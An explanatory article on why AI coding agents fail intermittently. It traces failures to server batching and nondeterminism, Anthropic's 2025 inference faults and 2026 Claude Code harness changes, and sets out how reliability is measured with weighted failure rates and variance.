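# Why AI coding agents fail only under some conditions, and how their reliability is measured

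## What a coding agent depends on, and what it means to fail only sometimes

A coding agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, reading files, running commands and editing code through a program that carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it until it has a result or runs out of time. Agents already do a good deal of professional programming. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which five agents submitted more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) to more than 61,000 projects within six months.

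A coding agent can repair a bug on one developer's laptop and fail to repair it on a colleague's, or succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon although the user has changed nothing. Some of this variation is chance, because language models produce text partly at random. Some of it comes from conditions, meaning anything outside the task that can change the result, such as the server hardware, the software version, the operating system, the memory limit or the length of the session. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that many apparent failures of the model start elsewhere in the system.

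### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test" into a terminal in a project folder. Anthropic's product documentation *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps for a nearly identical request: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model can't carry out any of these steps alone, because it only takes in and produces text. The agent program, which is the software around the model, builds its prompts, runs its commands and manages its memory. Many sources call this program the harness or scaffold.

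The agent program first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt for Codex: instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach), any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, the name of the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and finally the user's request, which is one line of a long text. The program sends all this to OpenAI's servers, which add a system message and set the order of the opening items.

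On the servers, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The server draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the server almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. If two runs of the same task differ by one token early on, that can lead the agent to open a different file, and the runs may have little in common after that.

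The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool, for instance a command that runs the tests. The agent program executes the command on the developer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small teaching agent whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to rebuild and resend the relevant history each time, and the prompt grows. The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. When the window is nearly full, the agent program replaces the long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost at that point. The model therefore receives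 the same request with different context in a new session than it does three hours into an old one.

The agent learns about the failing test entirely through the developer's machine, including its operating system, its shell, the current state of the project, and the project's dependencies (the outside libraries its code needs to run). Teams often use containers to keep this environment consistent. A container packages a program with its libraries and settings so that it runs in much the same way on different machines, and it can also cap the processor time and memory the program may use. The agent also depends on outside services, such as the registries that supply libraries and the tool servers that connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-session.

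| Layer | Its part in "fix this failing test" | Conditions that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model servers | Turn the prompt into the next message or command | Hardware, serving software, load, model version, temperature |
| Agent program | Builds prompts, runs commands, manages memory | Release, built-in instructions, set of tools, time limits |
| Session history | Supplies earlier messages and outputs | Length, compaction, instructions from earlier tasks |
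| Shell and operating system | Execute the commands | System, shell, permissions, processor and memory limits |
| Project and dependencies | Supply the code and the test | Branch, unsaved or uncommitted edits, library versions |
| Outside services | Supply packages, search results, extra tools | Availability, delays, usage limits, changed tool lists |

The agent program differs greatly between products and changes fast. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such programs, using a snapshot in circulation for Claude Code. The smallest has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source agent programs and found averages between 1.5 and 18 a week. In a session they reproduce, one of the programs installed an update without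 any action by the user, so the agent program can change even when the user has changed nothing.

### When the agent succeeds and its code fails

A coding agent can stop while the test still fails, or it can pass the test with code that later breaks on someone else's machine. The first failure depends on the conditions the agent works under, and the second on the conditions the finished code runs under, so a score for one doesn't measure the other.

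If an agent leaves a library off its list of dependencies, the code can still run on a machine that already has the library, which is one reason a test there can pass. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) describes an experiment in which several agents were explicitly asked for reproducible projects with complete lists of dependencies. The researchers then tried to run each project in a clean environment, using only what the agent had listed, and 68.3% worked. Some of the others ran after manual repair, which took 15 minutes on average. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) extended the question to three agents, four programming languages and fifty tasks. Some lists were incomplete, redundant or inconsistent in ways that functional tests do not detect, and different agents' lists for the same task agreed by as little as 7%.

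Such code may also fail silently, meaning that no error message appears and work continues on a wrong result. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, built more than fifteen applications with five coding tools and describes a journal application in which the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for an outside service. The call to the service failed, and the user saw a stock sentence in place of a summary of the day's entry.

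Asking an agent to look for these faults may be of limited help. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that human maintainers fixed with those that coding agents found. Bugs that appeared only in a specific environment, such as a particular platform, library version or regional setting, made up 10.8% of the maintainers' bugs and an average of 4.7% of the agents'. The agents' share never rose above 6.3% in any of 14 configurations. These figures suggest that agents tend to overlook such bugs, though they do not give the agents' detection rate.

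### Chance, a condition, or a condition nobody has noticed

If a coding agent asked to "fix this failing test" goes wrong once in twenty attempts, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

An agent can fail intermittently, on some attempts and not on others, by pure chance. Every condition stays the same, but the random draw of tokens occasionally leads the agent to fail, and each attempt has the same risk, say 5%. A failure can also depend on a condition, meaning that it is much more likely under some conditions than under others. For example, the agent might issue a command that works on Linux and macOS but not on Windows. In that case, a developer can find the condition and remove the cause. But if nobody has recorded the condition that matters, the user sees an intermittent failure that looks exactly like chance.

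In ordinary software, programmers call a test flaky if it can either pass or fail on unchanged code. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times under each of several processor, memory, disk and network limits. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs on a machine with four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory. It failed in 18 runs when they cut the memory to 0.5 GiB, and in 80 when they cut the processor to a tenth of one core. A developer who saw only the test results from a shared machine with a varying load would probably have attributed the failures to chance. In the whole dataset, 46.5% of flaky tests had failure rates that changed significantly with the available resources.

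That experiment did not involve a coding agent, but agents run tests like these to check their work, so limited CPU can mislead them by changing a test's result. Chance also affected the results, since the test passed in 220 of 300 runs even on a tenth of a core.

Software engineers have older names for part of this distinction. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) defines a Bohrbug as a fault that recurs under a well-defined set of conditions, which engineers may not yet understand, and a Mandelbug as one whose causes are so complex that it appears random. A Bohrbug with unknown conditions is an example of a hidden condition, which, unlike true randomness, can be resolved with more information. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the corresponding distinction for software in general. An assessor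 is uncertain partly because they don't know which inputs and conditions trigger a failure, and partly because they don't know which of them will occur in future use.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy, the overall success rate, cannot by itself distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They separately measure consistency, which is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs under identical conditions, and robustness, which is whether it still performs well when conditions change.

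### The failure rate as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic makes the role of conditions exact. Let w_c be the share of all use that takes place under condition c, and p_c the failure rate under that condition. The shares add up to 1, and the failure rate across all use is

P(fail) = Σ w_c p_c, summed over all conditions c.

Zhao gives the classical form of this sum, in which each possible input either makes the program fail or doesn't, and is weighted by how often it occurs. Two people using the same program can therefore have different failure rates, because their weights differ. To show how much the weights matter, Zhao uses a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that surfaces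 every five years.

A test has weights too. If a share v_c of the test runs takes place under condition c, the test reports Σ v_c p_c, and it understates the true failure rate by

Σ w_c p_c − Σ v_c p_c = Σ (w_c − v_c) p_c.

A negative result means that the test overstates the failure rate. The gap is zero if the test shares match the shares in use. It is also zero if the failure rate is the same under every condition, because the differences w_c − v_c add up to zero. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of the mix on models that answered reading questions, not on coding agents. It moved the weight of one of two question sets from 10% to 90% and changed nothing else. The estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted clearly, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly moved.

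A tester who knows the real shares can correct the estimate by measuring each p_c and weighting it by w_c instead of v_c. This works only for conditions the test covered, because a condition with v_c = 0 has no measured failure rate to reweight. The real shares are also uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from usage logs and argues that when the log is short, committing to a single prior belief about usage is rarely defensible.

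### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A fails 5% of the time on every machine, while agent B always fails on the 5% of machines that run one particular operating system and never fails on the others. The sum of the failure rates, weighted by each group's share of machines, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 for A and 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 for B. Both agents therefore score 95% on pass@1, the average share of tasks solved on a single attempt.

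If every user retries once after a failure, on the same machine and independently of the first attempt, A's failure rate drops to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. B's stays at 5% because the retry runs on the same operating system that caused the first failure. A retry helps only if it changes whatever caused the failure, so retrying on a randomly chosen machine would lower B's rate to 0.25% as well. A test that leaves out the rare operating system would still measure A's failure rate as 5%, but would measure B's as 0%. The formula gives the error for B as (0.05 − 0) × 1 + (0.95 − 1) × 0 = 0.05.

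Statisticians describe the same contrast through variance. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, single attempts have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for either agent. The law of total variance, which *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies to AI agents' scores, splits this figure into two parts. The variance within conditions is Σ w_c p_c (1 − p_c), and the variance between conditions is Σ w_c (p_c − P)², where P is P(fail).

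| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all machines | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate after one retry on the same machine | 0.25% | 5% |
| Variance within conditions | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Variance between conditions | 0 | 0.0475 |

The retry result follows from this split. The probability that two attempts on the same machine both fail is Σ w_c p_c², which equals P² plus the variance between conditions. That is 0.0025 + 0 = 0.0025 for A and 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05 for B. The intraclass correlation is the ratio of between-group variance to total variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) computes it with tasks as the groups. With machines as the groups, it would be 0 for A and 1 for B.

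Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks in 432 configurations each, varying the information it received, its reasoning, the instruction to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the model. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration. That share depends on the range of settings tested, and a wider range could have raised the share due to configuration. The variation within configurations may not all be chance, because an unrecorded condition that varies between runs would add to it. In the same way, agent B would look like agent A to anyone who pooled its runs without noting the operating system.

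## Failures that start in the servers that run the model

The number of other people sending requests to a model server at the same time can change the text the model produces for an unchanged prompt, even at temperature 0. Users almost never record this number. The variation seems to do little harm on average, but servers can also have faults. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Anthropic's Claude for some users while others saw nothing wrong.

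### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

At temperature 0 the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, and the cause lies in how computers add. A floating-point number keeps only a limited number of significant digits, and the computer rounds away the rest, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

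(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for 1e20. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

A language model computes the score of every possible next token from many sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) spread over many cores. GPUs can add the cores' results as they arrive, in an unpredictable order, but they rarely do so when a model generates text, and a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns exactly the same bits each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that this unpredictable order makes the output vary. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also calls such additions uncommon and points instead to the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together.

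The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the request is alone in its batch, each core takes half of the sum, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both cores have enough to do without splitting any sum, so one core computes the whole sum from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

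Suppose the GPU kept only three significant digits and the four numbers were 1000, 4, 4 and 4. In the split version, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, 4 + 4 gives 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. If the GPU adds the numbers from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1000. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the differences are much smaller. They change the output only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores.

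Besides affecting rounding, other people's requests can change which parts of a model process a token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which can have limited capacity. The experts a token passes through can then depend on what else is in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025). The output can also depend on whether the server reuses stored results for earlier text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a request in which the server reads 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50 more one at a time. The server groups the numbers in its calculations differently than if it had read all 150 at once. Coding agents are exposed to this because they resend a growing history at every step. Whether the server still has its stored results for that history or has to recompute them depends partly on how full its memory is.

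### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

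In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after such a split. They ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time and then again under load, generating 512 tokens of output each time. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens at the start. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common, because the model was now continuing from a different text.

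Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server would return the same text if it received exactly the same set of requests again, so the load is a hidden condition, even though its effect looks like chance to a user. Other tests are consistent with this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found bit-identical results for identical inputs once the hardware, the software, the number format and the division of the model between chips were fixed. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool-using agents at temperature 0 and found that only 100 of 180 pairs of runs on the same prompt gave identical output. But when the study repeated one set of 80 runs, every trajectory was identical to the original. The study suggests that a prompt's position in the sequence of runs may have mattered, but it doesn't establish the cause.

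Server load can change a model's text, and even which problems it solves, with hardly any effect on how many it solves. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16, and its accuracy also moved by only a fraction of a percentage point. A developer with one bug to fix may still notice the effect of load, since that bug can be among the few tasks whose outcome changes.

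The solutions to these problems are short. A coding agent produces far more text, so there are more opportunities for a near-tie. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same tasks and found that lowering the temperature delayed the first difference between runs but didn't prevent it. With one model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. On a task from the Django web framework, two runs of another model at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens before differing.

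### The remedy and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, one step of the model sums over everything in the conversation so far. If the usual kernel needs four cores for a history of 1,000 entries, it splits the history into four parts of 250, and a different number of cores would move the boundaries. The batch-invariant kernel always cuts every 256 entries, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

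Batch-invariant kernels are slower because no single order of addition is the fastest for every batch. In the lab's own test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with its normal kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program, and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

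Measurements from 2026 show that the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the workload. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching to batch-invariant kernels for that request cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, which included a code-editing workload, output fell by as much as 74%.

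Several designs try to make output repeatable with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast kernels, recompute it in batches of a fixed shape, and go back wherever the two results differ. They do this extra work only for requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad the later batches to a constant size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant mode but wastes computation when few requests are active. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is used. Their servers took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's own report on its model, also claims batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

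Existing deterministic modes aren't always deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the two best-known ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four reproduced their token scores exactly in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four sometimes gave different scores when the batch changed, when the server split the prompt differently, or when it reused stored results. These differences in the bits of the scores don't necessarily change which token the model produces. Identical output also requires identical hardware and software, which a company that serves millions of users from several kinds of chip can't offer for every request. Repeatable output isn't necessarily correct either, since a server can return the same wrong token every time.

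### Anthropic's incident of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and in late August the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail, using the company's own figures.

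| Fault | Models | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix deployed September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

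The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 unintentionally raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share never exceeded 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, so the risk depended heavily on which company's service a person used. Anthropic doesn't explain why the servers for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

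About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests can affect that many users because an agent sends a new request after almost every command. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind of server (1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30).

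The risks were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. With sticky routing, a given share of misrouted requests affects fewer users, but affects them repeatedly. For those users, retrying in the same conversation probably didn't help much, just as retrying on the same machine didn't help agent B in the earlier example.

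The second fault was a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

#### The compiler bug

To choose a token, Anthropic's servers keep only the most probable ones, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. They then sample one of them. The servers therefore have to find the most probable tokens quickly, even though a large model and its probabilities are spread over tens of chips.

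In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree. In a simplified example, one operation calculates a highest probability of 0.501 in 32 bits, and another keeps only the tokens that reach this value. If the second operation uses the 16-bit format, the same token's probability rounds to 0.5 and the token is dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0 but did not fix the cause.

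In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens to remove the mismatch. (Anthropic's account gives both August 25 and August 26 as the release date.) They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

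The same prompt could therefore succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on what else the server was doing. The symptoms also changed depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs).

The bug's effect is confirmed only on Haiku 3.5. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but reversed the change there as a precaution. For Opus 3, the evidence was user reports compatible with the bug. As a result, nobody knows exactly how many bad answers the bug caused. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

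Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. The incident doesn't contradict this, because the company describes three accidents rather than a policy. But it shows that a change in load balancing can unintentionally lower quality for some users.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has its engineers try the new version by hand, and gives it to a small group of users first. None of these checks revealed the faults. The company says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark for coding agents usually checks the finished code. If the agent writes a line with a stray Thai character, sees an error message and corrects the line, the run counts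 as a success, even though a user watching it would have noticed the mistake.

Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a wrong server raised a task's failure rate from 20% to 40%, and 0.8% of traffic went to such servers, the weighted sum from the previous section gives an overall rise of 0.008 × 0.2, or 0.16 percentage points. No ordinary benchmark run can distinguish that from chance. In the worst hour the rise would have been 3.2 points, but even that would have appeared only in a test whose requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests were not always routed that way.

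Anthropic could also have learned of the faults from user reports. But each fault had different symptoms and occurred at a different rate on each platform, so the reports contradicted one another and looked like random variation. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they kept engineers from examining the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

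### What one wrong token does to an agent

A person reading a chat answer may well ignore an odd word, but a coding agent keeps working from whatever it has written. If a wrong token changes a file name, the agent reads the wrong file, and everything it concludes from that file enters the prompt for the next step.

Let e be the probability that a step introduces an error serious enough to ruin the task, r the share of these errors that the agent later repairs, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, then

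P(fail) = 1 − (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

If 1% of steps contain an error and the agent repairs none of them, a 50-step run fails 39% of the time. If the agent repairs nine out of ten errors, the run fails 5% of the time. A server fault that slightly raises the error rate, e, can therefore add many failures in long runs or almost none, depending on the share of errors the agent repairs, r.

The steps of a real run are probably not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a long series of simple steps and found that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. Asking the model to check itself did not fully solve this. Showing it only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this is possible only when the task doesn't need older information. According to the summary of this research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*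 (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before each answer. The steps involved looking up and adding numbers, so the size of the effect in coding is uncertain.

Unlike the models in this experiment, coding agents can run their code. A syntax error stops the program with a message that usually gives the line number, and the agent can correct it in the next step. A wrong comparison sign is harder to catch, because the code still runs and only a test of that exact case would expose it. A false statement about the project can persist even longer. If the agent writes early on that a function is unused, no test will reveal the mistake until something depends on that function. If the wrong token ends up in a command that deletes files, the agent may discover the error but be unable to restore the files.

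An agent also needs a working server to correct its mistakes. During Anthropic's routing error, a request to correct a mistake was likely to go to the same wrong server that had produced it.

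## Failures that start in the agent program and the state of a session

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding, but this time Anthropic's servers were working normally. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change.

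### What the model receives on each turn

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one turn to the next, but its behaviour can change because it also depends on the text and settings that the agent program sends. These include the model's own earlier reasoning and an effort setting, as well as the instructions, tool definitions and history described earlier.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that this reasoning is ordinary text, though products usually hide it. Claude Code normally keeps it in the history so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. *RevengeBench* (2026) tested agents on working out a program's code from its behaviour. With the model fixed at GPT-5.5, it found that the effort setting and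 the choice of agent program changed the results by similar amounts.

The agent program also affects what a session costs. Servers keep their results for earlier text in a cache, but they can reuse them only up to the first point where the prompt has changed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), drawing on attempts to run coding agents on small open models, reports that a program can invalidate this cache by altering earlier messages, even while the conversation looks continuous to the user.

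### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | Models | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 | April 10 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of text | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 | April 20 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

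The lower effort setting was a deliberate trade-off. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message in the program. The program worked as designed, but users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On April 7 the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off.

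### The idle-session bug, turn by turn

Anthropic's cache discards a prompt after a period of inactivity. If a user returns to a session after more than an hour, the servers process the whole history again, which counts toward the user's limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a session holds 900,000 tokens and the first message after the break uses a significant part of the user's allowance.

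Anthropic wanted to make the first message after a break cheaper and faster. The cache was lost by then anyway, so Claude Code could leave out old reasoning at no extra cost. From March 26, the program was supposed to delete all but the latest block of reasoning once, when the session resumed, and then retain reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every later turn.

In a simplified example, a user takes a long break after the third turn of a session. R1 is the model's reasoning from the first turn, R2 from the second, and so on.

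| Turn | Earlier reasoning the model should have received | Earlier reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the first after the break | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |

The model could still see its earlier commands and edits, but it gradually lost the reasons for them. Suppose it had concluded on turn 3 that it must not rename a function, because another project used it. By turn 5 that conclusion would be gone unless the model had also written it in a visible message. The model might then reread the same files or rename the function. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

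A user could make the loss worse by sending a message while the agent was still running a command. The message started a new turn, and the program dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

The bug also increased the cost Anthropic had wanted to reduce. Each deletion changed the history, so the servers had to process later parts of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, but it gives no figures.

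### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bug

The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests of individual parts of the program, end-to-end tests of the whole program, and further automated checks. Anthropic's employees used the product without noticing the fault.

A test could expose this bug only if it left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued it for several turns. Reviewers could in principle have found the bug by reading the code, but it arose from the interaction of Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature. Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the change, with access to all the code repositories needed to understand it. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

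Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and involved how servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Some people work every day in long-idle sessions, which the company calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. He reported this in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog note named after Anthropic's account. In the weighted sum from the first section, idle sessions would have a weight of more than a half for him, but zero in any test that always starts a new session.

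### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released the line with the model on April 16.

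While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed individual lines from the system prompt to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from one of these lines for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew that line on April 20. The company doesn't state how many evaluations it ran or how much scores on this one normally vary. With enough evaluations, the score on one will fall by chance, though a drop for two models makes that explanation less likely. Anthropic adds that the line harmed performance in combination with other prompt changes.

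Anthropic does not explain why a limit on visible text would make code worse. One possible reason is that models do some of their reasoning in that text. In the experiments of *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), most of the agents' visible replies contained a short reasoning note, and these notes stay in the history even if the program deletes the separate reasoning blocks. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that instructions that shorten answers appeared to harm reasoning, although it studied task-oriented dialogue, not coding.

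### How much an agent needs its earlier reasoning

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with the idle-session bug. It deleted different parts of an agent's reasoning during an office task. The agent scored 0.87 both with all its reasoning and with only the latest block, which is what the Claude Code bug usually left in place. The score fell to 0.76 without the latest block and to 0.67 without any earlier reasoning. If coding sessions behave the same way, the bug reduced performance mostly when users interrupted the agent's work.

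The same study also cleared the agent's reasoning after the agent had written its code to disk. The score did not change, but the agent then produced more than twice as much new reasoning. An agent can apparently recover much of what it has lost from its own files, but it needs extra reasoning to do so.

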